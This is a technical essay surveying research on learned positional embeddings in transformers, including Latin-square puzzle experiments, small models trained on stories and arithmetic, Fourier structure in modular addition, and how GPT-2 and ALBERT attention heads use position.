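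### A four-by-four puzzle

In *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024) studied a case where position is essential and the correct layout is known. Their main task uses a Latin square, a simplified relative of Sudoku. In a 4 × 4 grid, some cells hold one of four symbols, one cell is marked with a question mark, and the rest are blank. Each symbol may appear only once in each row and column, and the model has to name the symbol that belongs in the marked cell. The easiest puzzles can be solved from a single row or column, while the hardest require combining three.

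The model receives the 16 cells as a flattened list. It has four layers with one attention head each, and its position table has 16 rows of 160 numbers each. Ito and colleagues trained it on 8,000 puzzles and tested it on puzzles chosen to differ substantially from all 8,000.

They varied only the size of the initial position vectors. They drew each entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and tried 20 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.0 with 15 random seeds each. They then repeated the experiment with weight decay. For the runs without weight decay, the last column of the table compares the attention weights with those of a model that received a fixed two-dimensional sinusoidal encoding. A value of 1 would mean an exact match.

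| σ | Accuracy on new puzzles | Accuracy with weight decay | Attention similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.836 |
| 0.2 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.838 |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 99.3% | 0.748 |
| 1.0 | 89.4% | 99.3% | 0.685 |
| 1.5 | 61.6% | 98.5% | 0.657 |
| 2.0 | 37.7% | 58.6% | 0.577 |

Without weight decay, all these models solved every training puzzle, so training accuracy doesn't distinguish them. On new puzzles, the models with σ = 2.0 scored only somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. Around σ = 1.5, accuracy also depended heavily on the seed, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

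Reducing σ doesn't always improve accuracy. At σ = 0.01, accuracy fell to 58.8% with Adam, the optimiser used in the main experiments, but was 88.5% with plain gradient descent. Ito and colleagues attribute the drop to the way Adam adapts its step sizes. They also caution that the best σ may depend on the task and the architecture. GPT-2's software default of 0.02 could therefore still suit GPT-2, even though it would be a poor choice for this puzzle model with Adam.

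### Rotating a learned table onto the true grid

Ito and colleagues checked whether the tables themselves contained the grid by comparing each one with the two-dimensional sinusoidal encoding, which has 80 columns for the row number and 80 for the column number. Directly subtracting one table from the other would be meaningless, because the order and orientation of a learned table's columns are arbitrary.

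Orthogonal Procrustes alignment removes this arbitrariness. Given a learned table P and a target table G, it finds the rotation or reflection R that makes

‖PR − G‖

as small as possible, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition PᵀG = UΣVᵀ, which gives R = UVᵀ. Since R leaves all dot products unchanged, it cannot create a grid in a table that lacks one. Two tables of this shape match exactly after alignment only if they have the same similarity matrix.

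The remaining distance to the true grid was smallest for tables with small initial vectors. Across the values of σ, this distance had a rank correlation of −0.98 with accuracy on new puzzles, so the settings that produced tables closer to the grid also generalised better.

This correlation is less conclusive than it looks, because σ affects the distance even without any learning. Before training, a table with σ = 2.0 has a size ‖P‖ of about 101, while the sinusoidal table has a size of about 36. No rotation can bring them closer than 101 − 36 = 65. With σ = 0.2, the initial size is about 10, so the distance cannot exceed 36 + 10 = 46. Ito and colleagues describe a rotation but no rescaling, so large vectors that barely changed during training would count as far from the grid because they are long.

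Scaling all tables to the same size before aligning them would make the evidence stronger, as would checking whether, among the 15 seeds at a single σ, models whose tables are closer to the grid also generalise better. The attention results are less vulnerable to differences in scale, because the softmax gives every token's attention weights the same total. The similarity between a model's attention weights and those of the grid model had a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy.

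The sinusoidal target is also stricter than the puzzle requires. It places row 1 closer to row 2 than to row 4, but the rule of a Latin square only concerns whether two cells share a row or column. Swapping two whole rows of a valid square gives another valid square. Unless the puzzle generator favoured certain arrangements, learning the order of the rows would not have helped the model solve the puzzle. An ideal learned table could therefore have the same similarity between any two different rows, with no waves, and so not match the target perfectly.

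### Comparison with fixed, relative and rotary schemes

Many position schemes that work for text assume that closeness in the list is meaningful, but in the flattened puzzle it isn't. Ito and colleagues compared eight options, with and without weight decay.

| Position scheme | Accuracy | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed two-dimensional sinusoids | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Learned vectors, σ = 0.2 | 95.6% | 99.4% |
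| Relative position along the list | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Fixed random vectors | 88.8% | 98.7% |
| Rotary encoding along the list | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Fixed one-dimensional sinusoids | 78.1% | 87.2% |
| No position, no mask | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| No position, causal mask | 31.4% | 35.2% |

The learned vectors perform nearly as well as the encoding with the grid built in, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their lead over relative position was significant (p = 0.03). But these results use σ = 0.2, the best of 20 settings on the same test puzzles, so they slightly overstate how well the learned vectors perform. At σ = 0.4, the learned vectors scored 92.9%, barely ahead of relative position.

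A model with fixed random position vectors solves 88.8% of new puzzles, about the same as one with learned vectors that start at σ = 1.0. The random vectors have no row or column structure, so the model's other weights must have learned which vectors belong to the same row or column.

Since random vectors can work this well, the lack of a visible grid alone cannot explain why learned vectors with σ = 2.0 reach only 37.7%. Very large position vectors probably also overwhelm the token vectors, making the symbols harder to read.

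### Networks in place of a grid

Position vectors can also recover groups that have no spatial layout. Ito and colleagues simulated 15 interacting units in three clusters of five. Each unit's activity depended on its own past, random noise, and the other units, with much stronger influences within a cluster than between clusters. The model received the activity of all 15 units at one moment, with half the values hidden, and had to fill in the hidden ones. It was given no information about the clusters.

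With learned vectors that started at σ = 0.1, the similarity matrix clearly showed the three clusters. The other schemes did not recover them as well. "Position" here only identifies which unit a value comes from. Units whose values help predict each other developed similar vectors, and it is useful to think about image patches the same way.

The last experiment used brain scans of 100 resting people from the public Human Connectome Project dataset. The researchers divided the cortex into 360 regions and trained the model on 70 people to predict hidden activity from the visible regions. On the other 30 people, with 90% of the values hidden, learned vectors that started at σ = 0.1 or 0.2 gave the lowest error. Relative position gave the highest error, as one might expect when the regions are listed in a largely arbitrary order.

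Ito and colleagues also report that the small-σ vectors best matched 12 known functional networks, which are groups of regions that tend to be active together even when far apart in the brain. This result depends on a questionable step, because they describe rotating the vectors of individual regions to match each other before measuring the distance between them. The rotation is unnecessary because all rows of a table already share the same coordinates. It can also turn any single vector to point in the same direction as any other, leaving only a difference in length. If they aligned the vectors in pairs, the reported networks reflect vector lengths, not directions. The simulated clusters are cleaner evidence because they appear in plain cosine similarities.

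### How large initial vectors hide what training adds

Ito and colleagues explain the effect of σ with a theory developed for simpler networks. In this theory, networks with large initial weights tend to fit their training data while keeping most of their random starting structure (lazy learning). Networks with small initial weights have to build new structure to fit the data (rich learning).

If the puzzle model starts with large random position vectors, each cell's vector is already distinct, so the network can memorise the training puzzles without making the vectors of related cells similar. With small starting vectors, the cells are almost indistinguishable at first. Training then has to enlarge the differences between them, and it enlarges those that help solve puzzles.

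The initial vectors can also hide structure that training does add. A trained vector is the sum of its random starting value and the change made by training. Suppose training adds the same component, of length 3, to the vectors of two cells in the same row. The random part has an average squared length of 160σ², and the random parts of two cells are nearly perpendicular, so the expected cosine similarity is about

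9 / (9 + 160σ²)

The cosine is 0.58 for σ = 0.2, 0.05 for σ = 1.0 and 0.01 for σ = 2.0. Two unrelated random vectors with 160 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.08, so the shared component is obvious at σ = 0.2 but would be indistinguishable from noise at σ = 1.0 and above, even though the learned change is the same.

Weight decay weakens the random part because it shrinks everything that the training signal does not maintain. This fits the improvement from 89.4% to 99.3% at σ = 1.0. Weight decay may also help explain why the Vision Transformer's table is so readable, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a value of 0.1, which they describe as high.

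### When a position matrix looks random

A random-looking matrix is therefore not evidence that the model ignores position or has failed to learn the layout. Some rows may never have been trained, as seems true of the last rows of some BERT tables. The initial values may hide structure that training added. Or other weights may have learned to use random vectors, as they must have done with the fixed vectors in the puzzle model.

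To look for hidden structure, one can subtract a saved copy of the initial table from the trained table, which leaves only the change made by training. The similarity matrix of that change should show the grid if training added one. If the initial table is unavailable but models trained from several seeds are, averaging their similarity matrices reduces the random off-diagonal entries and leaves the pattern they share. For a single trained image model, one can average similarity over all pairs of patches with the same horizontal and vertical separation, although this assumes that similarity depends only on separation.

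Finding out whether the other weights have learned to interpret random position vectors requires examining the position-to-position term PMPᵀ, where the rows of P are the position vectors and M is a head's query-key matrix. In the puzzle model, 16 random vectors with 160 entries are almost certainly linearly independent, so there is a matrix P⁺ for which PP⁺ is the identity. For any 16 × 16 table of scores T, setting M = P⁺T(P⁺)ᵀ then gives PMPᵀ = T exactly. The head can therefore produce any pattern of attention between cells, even when the position vectors are random.

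A random-looking position table is more plausible in a tiny model with few positions than in a model the size of GPT-2. GPT-2 small's table has more positions than columns, and each head can use at most 64 directions, so a head cannot produce an arbitrary table of scores between positions. The model's position vectors have to be arranged so that heads can usefully compare positions along a few directions.

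## Small models trained on stories, Shakespeare and arithmetic

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can choose the training data and watch structure form in the position matrix. Halvdansson trained a model of 89 million parameters for two passes through TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language, and saved snapshots of the position matrix along the way. The model has 12 layers with four heads each, vectors of 512 numbers and 256 positions.

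### Structure forming during training

In a heat map of the whole matrix, streaks gradually form along the position axis as neighbouring positions within a column take on similar values. No such streaks form along the other axis, because the order of the columns is arbitrary.

To measure the streaks, Halvdansson computed each column's autocorrelation, which is its correlation with a copy of itself shifted by a given number of positions. He averaged the absolute values over all columns for shifts of 0 to 20. Nearby positions clearly have related values, although the correlation fades faster with distance than in the sinusoidal encoding.

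Taking absolute values keeps this average above zero even when the embeddings have no structure. In a column of 256 independent random numbers, an autocorrelation is typically about ±0.06, so the absolute values average about 0.05. Taking absolute values also makes the average depend on the choice of coordinates. Averaging each diagonal of the centred similarity matrix would avoid both problems.

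Individual columns are much less regular than sinusoids. Halvdansson found it hard to tell by eye whether the three he plotted show any drift or autocorrelation. GPT-2 small's largest columns, by contrast, are nearly pure waves or straight lines. Halvdansson's model made two passes through TinyStories, which is far less training than GPT-2 received, so its table may still contain much of its random initialization. Three columns are also a small sample, and the clean curves in GPT-2 come from the 60 largest of its 768 columns.

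The entries of each position vector stay roughly Gaussian throughout training, while their standard deviation grows. Halvdansson tentatively suggests that learned vectors contain more information than sinusoidal ones, whose values are more concentrated. But random noise is Gaussian too, so we can't tell from the distribution whether the entries hold information or are left over from the random initialization. The growing standard deviation probably means that the learned part of each vector is outgrowing the random part.

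### From slow decay to continuity

As the vectors settle, similarity falls off more slowly on either side of the main diagonal. Halvdansson's link between slow decay and gradual change takes the form of an inequality. For position vectors scaled to length 1, the condition

pᵢ · pⱼ ≥ 1 − C|i − j|

is equivalent to

‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² ≤ 2C|i − j|

by the identity for the squared distance between unit vectors. If similarity falls by at most C per position, the vectors cannot jump. With C = 0.01, neighbours are at most 0.14 apart and positions four places apart are at most 0.28 apart. Halvdansson remarks that the index here is the embedding dimension, but this must be a slip for position, since the matrix compares positions.

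Every finite table satisfies the inequality if C is large enough, so the useful measurement is the smallest C that works. An untrained table with nearly orthogonal rows needs a C of about 1. A small C is not evidence of waves, because the bound on the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, as the typical distance covered by a random walk does.

The shape of the similarity curve near the diagonal is more informative. If the vectors lie on a smooth curve such as a helix, the distance between them at first grows in proportion to the number of positions separating them, so similarity falls with the square of that number and the peak is rounded. If the vectors follow a random walk, similarity falls linearly from a sharp peak. Noise left over from initialization adds a spike at zero separation, because the noise in each row is unrelated to the noise in the others.

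### Shakespeare and addition

Song and Zhong trained two small models with GPT-2's general design. One learned to predict Shakespeare's text a character at a time and had six layers, six heads and 128 positions. The other learned to complete sums such as "12345+67890=" and had four layers, four heads and 33 positions, just enough for a sum of two ten-digit numbers and its answer.

They measured how much of the similarity matrix comes from its ten lowest frequencies on each axis. They also tested the Shakespeare model on Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 and BERT on computer code, to see whether smoothness persists when the text changes.

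| Model | Positions | Share in the ten lowest frequencies | Share if all vectors were orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 512 | 99.5% | 2% |
| BERT | 512 | 70.2% | 2% |
| Shakespeare model | 128 | 84.0% | 8% |
| Addition model | 33 | about 50% | 30% |

The last column is a baseline for vectors with no similarity to each other. Their similarity matrix is the identity, which the cosine transform leaves unchanged, so the first ten frequencies contain ten of the n equal diagonal entries. The baseline is high for the addition model because it has only 33 positions, so ten frequencies cover almost a third of the range. The addition model's 50% is therefore even further from GPT-2's result than it looks. In a heat map, the addition model's similarity matrix breaks into patches with sharp edges.

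BERT's score of 70% complicates the contrast Song and Zhong draw between language and arithmetic, because it shows that a model trained on ordinary text can also have a good deal of high-frequency structure.

### Position means include the tokens

These figures all come from position means in the activations, not from P. These means nearly match P at GPT-2's input, but not in the addition model, where the average token varies a great deal with position. Song and Zhong used numbers of 5 to 10 digits, so the plus sign, which follows the first number, always falls in positions 5 to 10, counting from 0.

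The equals sign could make the similarity matrix look fractured even if P were smooth. If both numbers in a sum have the same length n, the equals sign falls at position 2n + 1, so it appears only at odd positions from 11 to 21. The mean at position 13 would then include part of the equals sign's token vector, while the means at 12 and 14 would not.

The opposite error is also possible, because the Shakespeare model's 84% may come partly from the mask. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) finds that in left-to-right models without position vectors, masked attention makes the activations of nearby tokens similar. Computing PPᵀ from the two models' weights would show how smooth their tables are.

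### Does a fractured pattern limit generalisation?

The addition model gets more than 99% of new sums right when the numbers have lengths it was trained on, but it fails on shorter ones. Song and Zhong think the lack of smoothness is probably an intrinsic bottleneck for arithmetic. They also trained a version with rotary encoding and found the same fractured pattern in its activations.

| Digits per number | Accuracy with learned vectors | Accuracy with rotary encoding |
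|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 38.5% |

Both models are fractured and both fail, but this is weak evidence that the fracturing causes the failure. A simpler explanation is that short sums put symbols in positions where the model has never seen them. In "12+34=", the plus sign is at position 2, where every training example had a digit.

The same explanation works for the rotary model, which depends on distances. Each digit of the first number is m + 1 places from the matching digit of the second, where m is the second number's length. That distance ranged from 6 to 11 in training but from 2 to 5 in the short sums. The rotary model did best on four-digit sums, whose distance of 5 is closest to the training range.

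*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) seems to predict the opposite result, but its theorem assumes a different number format. The theorem states that a model with absolute position vectors and unlimited training on n-digit addition will succeed on shorter numbers and fail on longer ones. It treats a short number as having zeros in its unused places, so the digits stay aligned by place value. In Song and Zhong's format, shortening the first number moves everything after it.

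Models without position vectors can also fail on new lengths. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to sort lists of 16 numbers. They left out position vectors because, they argue, a model that encodes absolute position cannot handle lists longer than those in training. In preliminary experiments, position vectors had also made the learned algorithms harder to interpret.

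Even so, only some of their models could sort longer lists, depending on the initial weights. Models that used both attention layers sorted them almost perfectly, but models that relied on one layer did not. The one-layer models fail on consecutive integers even in short lists, and a longer list drawn from the same range has more numbers that are close together. This failure comes from the values in the list, so smoother position vectors would not obviously help.

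Length is also a problem in copying, although every token has to move by the same distance. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) analyses a small rotary model trained to copy strings of zeros and ones up to 100 symbols long. The model locates the next symbol partly by position and partly by matching the surrounding symbols, but matching is unreliable when the string repeats itself. None of the position methods in the study worked on longer strings.

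### Digits with distinct roles

For addition problems, the embeddings of neighbouring positions ought to differ, because a model that confuses the tens with the hundreds gets the answer wrong. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) lists the input positions that each digit of the answer depends on. In its example, the second digit depends on positions 1, 2, 22 and 23. Two of these hold the digits to be added, and the other two determine whether to carry a one. The digits in each pair are 21 positions apart.

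Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer models with rotary encoding that add three-digit numbers. Digits with the same place value are four positions apart, and attention in the first layer pairs them, forming a staircase pattern. The second layer's attention then determines where to carry a one, and its feed-forward step adds the one. All six models became perfectly accurate, but they handled six-digit sums only after fine-tuning or with a few longer sums in the training data.

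*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) shows similar staircases for numbers of 5, 10 and 15 digits. The model in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) has a similar pattern, attending to the matching digits and, less strongly, to the digits before them. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covers 46 small models, of which 29 exceeded 99.99% accuracy on numbers of up to 13 digits. All the accurate models had the same basic circuit, though the heads that carried out each part varied between models.

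Attention this precise requires large weights if the position vectors vary smoothly. To put 99 times as much weight on one digit as on its neighbour, a head needs a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, between their scores. Position alone contributes the dot product of pᵢM/√d_k with the difference between the two position vectors. For unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99, that difference has a length of 0.14, so pᵢM/√d_k must have a length of at least 33 to produce the full gap. For orthogonal unit vectors, the minimum is 3.3. Weight decay penalises large weights, so one would expect training to separate the vectors of neighbouring digits.

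Position vectors designed by hand for arithmetic also separate the digits. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) introduces an encoding in which each digit place has its own block of coordinates, so the vectors for different places are orthogonal. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) instead gives every digit of the same significance the same vector. During training, the numbering starts at a random value, which also trains the vectors needed for longer numbers. Models trained on numbers of at most 20 digits generalise to 100 digits and beyond.

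These shared vectors start again with each new number, so their similarity matrix, taken in input order, has sharp breaks and bright bands far from the diagonal. The models still generalise much better than usual, which is strong evidence that length generalisation doesn't require the vectors to change smoothly along the text. They may still change smoothly from one digit place to the next.

Distinct digit roles can't fully explain Song and Zhong's result, however, because a digit's position in their data doesn't determine its role. If the numbers are written in the usual order, position 3 holds the tens digit of a five-digit number and the millions digit of a ten-digit one. Training the same model on numbers padded to a fixed length would better test whether roles matter. If they do, the rows of P should become easier to group by digit place.

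### Algorithmic tasks with orderly position vectors

Some models trained on artificial data have unfractured position vectors. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) built a one-layer model whose vectors have two entries, so its eight position vectors can be drawn on a scatter plot without principal component analysis. The model reads a sequence of integers and plus signs, and after each plus sign it must produce the most recent even number.

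The model's position vectors lie in order along one axis, from position 0 at one end to position 7 at the other. This order develops gradually over 20,000 training steps. Eight random points would line up in ascending or descending order along a given axis only about once in 20,000 trials, so the order is very unlikely to be an accident. It is useful because the model has to favor later even numbers over earlier ones. A steady change in one direction is enough for this, and the vectors show no wave pattern.

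*Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a model that learns to convert one Dyck path into another. A Dyck path is a sequence of up and down steps that starts and ends at the same level and never goes below it. Nearby positions in this model again have similar learned vectors, so smoothness seems to depend on how a task uses position, not only on whether the training data is language.

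In *Spiking Sequence Machines and Transformers* (2026), a model with a learned table mastered a copying task in about 500 steps and ended with a lower error than one with fixed sinusoids. The comparison used a single random seed. A learned table can develop waves during training, so the result shows only that the model doesn't need waves at the start.

Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, tries to predict the geometry of a learned position table from its training data. In this theory, the ideal distance between two position vectors reflects how much the token distributions at those positions differ. Sinusoidal encodings are close to ideal when the distributions change smoothly along the text. Cirrincione conjectures that trained vectors preserve the order of these distances, but proves it only in a simplified regime where training is approximately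 linear.

The theory does not fully account for addition. If the digits in Song and Zhong's sums are random, positions 1 to 4 all have the same token distribution, so under the theory the ideal distance between their vectors is zero. But the model must distinguish these positions to align the digits correctly. The token distribution at each position is not enough to predict the table, because the task also depends on how positions relate to each other.

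### Fourier structure in modular addition

Some arithmetic models do have clear Fourier structure, but in the token matrix. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). The input has three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign.

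They took the Fourier transform of the token matrix along the vocabulary, from 0 to 112. Only six frequencies had substantial strength, and the rest of the network used five of them, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles.

The model uses these waves to add two numbers, a and b. For each frequency ω, the token matrix supplies the sine and cosine of ωa and ωb. The attention and feed-forward steps combine them into the sine and cosine of ω(a + b), using the same trigonometric identities that shift a sinusoidal position vector from one position to another. The output weights then score each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

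The model needs several frequencies to separate the correct answer from wrong answers that score almost as high on a single frequency. If it used only the frequency of 14 cycles, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 8 × 14 is one short of 113. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, against 5 for the correct one.

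Nanda and colleagues confirmed the role of these frequencies by removing them, which reduced performance to chance. Removing the other 95% slightly improved performance. Local smoothness cannot explain the waves either, because the vectors for consecutive numbers have a cosine similarity of about −0.4 if the five frequencies have equal strength in the token matrix.

None of this is evidence about position vectors. The model has a learned position matrix, but its three rows allow only one frequency besides the constant. The model also has little need to distinguish the first number from the second, because a + b equals b + a.

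Later work supports the link between the waves and the task. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), Singh, Misra and Orvieto moved layer normalisation to different places in a similar model. This greatly changed how quickly the model generalised, but every variant that generalised developed a periodic token matrix. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies Fourier features in a plain two-layer network without attention. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) finds that once a model generalises, its token vectors also take on the structure of the task in graph completion and number comparison.

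For multiplication, the waves appear only after the numbers are reordered. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) sorts them by discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give each number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, the number 2 is 3² and the number 4 is 3⁴. Their product is 3⁶, which is 1, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. In this order, the principal components of the token matrix look sinusoidal.

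A Fourier transform of a position matrix also assumes that text order is the relevant order. In a model trained on sums of a fixed length, sorting the matrix's rows by digit place could reveal a regular pattern that looks broken up in text order.

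## Whether the model uses what the position matrix shows

Nanda and colleagues had grounds to call the waves in their token matrix a mechanism because removing them reduced the model's performance to chance. Patterns in the position matrix P need a similar test, because each attention head applies its own query-key matrix M to P, which can remove most of the structure visible in a plot of P.

### What to read for each head

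The position-to-position term, PMPᵀ, is the table to inspect for a single head. If M gives no weight to the plane in which GPT-2's helix turns, PMPᵀ has no wave, even when PPᵀ has a clear one. Two heads in the same layer can therefore use the same position vectors quite differently.

Adding the same number to every entry in a row of PMPᵀ leaves the softmax output unchanged, so only differences within a row matter. In a left-to-right model, the mask removes every entry above the main diagonal. If the entries in each row rise from left to right, the largest are at the far right of the matrix, but the head attends most to the latest unmasked tokens.

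GPT-2 also adds a fixed bias to each query, and the product of this bias with each position's key is a second purely positional term. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* therefore splits the first layer's scores into six terms instead of four. The key bias needs no term because it adds the same amount to every score in a row. The query bias helps produce the attention sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 11 this bias tends to point away from the keys at every position except the first.

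### Looking back by rotation

Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle, with row t equal to r(cos ωt, sin ωt). A rotation through the angle ωN turns pᵢ into pᵢ₋N, the vector N places earlier. If M is this rotation multiplied by a strength c, the position-to-position term is

pᵢMpⱼᵀ = c r² cos(ω(i − N − j))

This is largest at j = i − N. The matrix depends on N but not on i, so the same weights attend N places back from any position in the text. A commenter on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggested that the helix makes this operation possible, perhaps with a different N in each head.

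*Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) constructs such a head for a proof, but it is difficult to make one attend precisely to a single position. With n positions around the circle, the target's lead over its neighbours in attention score is proportional to 1 − cos(2π/n). For n = 512, the wavelength in GPT-2 small, this factor is only 0.000075. The target needs a lead of 4.6 to get 99 times a neighbour's weight, which would require c r² to be about 61,000.

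A head can separate neighbours far more easily on the slope of the wave than at its peak. If M turns the query a quarter-circle forward, the score for a token D places back is −c r² sin(ωD), which falls by about 0.0123 c r² per place near D = 0. The same lead of 4.6 then requires a c r² of only about 370. The peak is 128 places ahead, where the mask hides it, so the current token has the highest score among nearby tokens.

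On a circle, this approach has a problem with distant tokens because the score peaks again 384 places back. The helix's steady advance along its axis can solve this problem. If the query has a component that is the same at every position, M can combine it with the key's position along the axis to produce a score that rises steadily with j. Within a row, this is the same as a penalty proportional to distance. A penalty a little over a fifth as steep as the wave's initial slope is enough to keep every earlier token's score below the current one's.

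A varying query component would not work as well, because if M compared the axis positions of query and key directly, the score would contain the product ij and its slope would depend on the query's position. A helix makes a shift-invariant head possible, but whether the head is shift-invariant depends on M.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* identifies a linear component and a sinusoidal component in GPT-2's position vectors. The linear component acts like ALiBi's distance penalty. Together, the two make attention in the first layer favour nearby tokens, regardless of what the tokens are.

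*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a trained model that rotates its representation of the number of characters in a line of text, rather than of token position. The model represents this count as a curve in several dimensions. It can rotate the curve to line up with its representation of the line width, so that a dot product detects when only a few characters remain. If the count were stored along a single direction, a linear map could only stretch or reverse it, so this method would not work.

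### What layer normalisation changes

With layer normalisation, the position-to-position term in GPT-2 becomes pᵢMpⱼᵀ/(σᵢσⱼ), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the entries in the summed token and position vector at position i. Dividing by σᵢ scales the whole row of scores equally, which makes the attention sharper or flatter. σⱼ varies along the row with the token at position j, so even this term depends slightly on the tokens.

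In GPT-2 small, the dependence is weak enough to ignore for many purposes. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a 2025 post by Gibson, replaces each first-layer key with an approximation that separates position from content. The resulting attention patterns typically differ from the true ones by about 5% of the attention. This fits the nearly uniform length of the position vectors, about 3.35 after the first 100 positions. However, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, also by Gibson, finds that the model is more sensitive to this effect near position 1,000 than near the middle of the table.

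Normalisation can also bend a straight line of position vectors into a curve that helps the model measure distance. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) shows that a simple linear position code can produce attention that falls off with distance approximately as a bell curve. Suppose position x has the vector (x, 1). Scaling it to length 1 places it on an arc at the angle arctan x. For small x and y, the dot product of two such vectors is about 1 − (x − y)²/2, which the softmax turns into a bell curve. Without the constant 1, scaling would send all positive positions to the same point. A model can therefore measure distance without a curved table, and the shape that reaches the head may differ from the shape in P.

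### Positional patterns in ALBERT's heads

Wennberg and Henter calculated the average effect of position on each first-layer head of ALBERT base by replacing every token vector with the vocabulary average. The resulting tables are nearly shift-invariant for all 12 heads. Some heads give more weight to the previous or next token, others to several tokens on either side, and others are hardly affected by position. The similarity matrix PPᵀ cannot show these differences because all the heads share it.

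This calculation covers more than PMPᵀ, because the average token vector also interacts with the position vectors. It leaves out layer normalisation, which could change the details.

They also tested whether these patterns could replace the position vectors. They fitted a smooth function of distance to each head's pattern, added it to the attention scores of a model without position vectors, and fine-tuned the model on each task. The table shows the median accuracy over five runs.

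| Task | With position vectors | Without them | With fitted distance functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 83.8 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.2 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| Answers to questions (QNLI) | 91.6 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.9 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| Entailment, small dataset (RTE) | 72.9 | 62.1 | 62.8 |

The functions recover more than half of the loss on MNLI but only about a quarter or less on the other tasks. The positional patterns evidently help, but they don't account for everything the position vectors do. The replacement also removes positional information from the values that heads pass on, and the original model had learned to use that information. Training such a model fully from scratch would be a fairer test of whether distance alone is enough, but Wennberg and Henter lacked the computing resources to do so.

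### Positional patterns in GPT-2's heads

In GPT-2 small's first layer, the query and key weights overlap with the main directions of P far more than chance would predict. The expected squared overlap between two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions is 1/768, or about 0.0013. The value weights also overlap with P more than chance, so this layer may pass position information on as well as use it to direct attention. These overlaps show which directions the weights respond to, but not what a head computes from them.

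Song and Zhong found that the whole query-key matrix M is approximately the sum of a low-rank part, which acts on a few position directions, and a diagonal part. The diagonal part multiplies matching entries of the two tokens' vectors and adds the results. Positive diagonal entries raise the score when the tokens are alike, and negative entries lower it. The split can't be exact if all 768 diagonal entries are nonzero, because the diagonal part then has rank 768, while M has rank at most 64. It is still a useful way to separate comparing positions from comparing content.

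Song and Zhong found that the positional part favours the current position in over 43% of GPT-2's heads. These heads can still attend to other positions, because the content part can outweigh the positional part.

*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* examines in more detail the 12 heads that read P directly. It computes how each head would distribute its attention if every earlier token had the same content, with "the" as the current word at position 400.

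| First-layer heads | Positional pattern or behaviour |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | mostly the last 5 tokens |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | exponential decay over about 50 tokens |
| 1, 5 | almost entirely earlier copies of the current token |
| 11 | unclear |

The pattern for heads 3, 4 and 7 is mostly shift-invariant, which is useful because these heads help combine word pieces, such as "Liber" and "tarian", that should look the same wherever they occur. Of the two heads that find duplicates, head 5 finds copies almost anywhere and head 1 finds only nearby ones. *Positional kernels of attention heads* distinguishes sharp local decay, slow decay and uniform attention across the first layer, and reports that each head's pattern changes little with the current word.

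Another way to find positional heads, which also works in later layers, is to examine their average attention. Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, tests whether a head's average attention matrix commutes with a group of permutations. For cyclic shifts, applying the shift before or after the matrix gives the same result exactly when the matrix is circulant. Thornton replaces heads that pass the test with a fixed convolution, which applies the same weights to neighbours at every position. A successful replacement would show that a head doesn't need to adapt to the words, but not whether its pattern came from P or from the mask.

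### Replacing neighbouring rows with their average

Replacing each group of neighbouring rows with its average directly tests whether GPT-2 small needs precise position vectors. With groups of 5, 10 or 20, the output hardly changes. Asked to repeat a list ending in "apple", the model still predicts "apple" with more than 99% confidence, even when 20 consecutive tokens share one position vector. Performance starts to break down at groups of around 50 to 100.

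The main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also attend to the previous token almost as before after the change, even though the averaged table doesn't show which of ten tokens came last. L4H11 means head 11 in layer 4, with both counted from 0.

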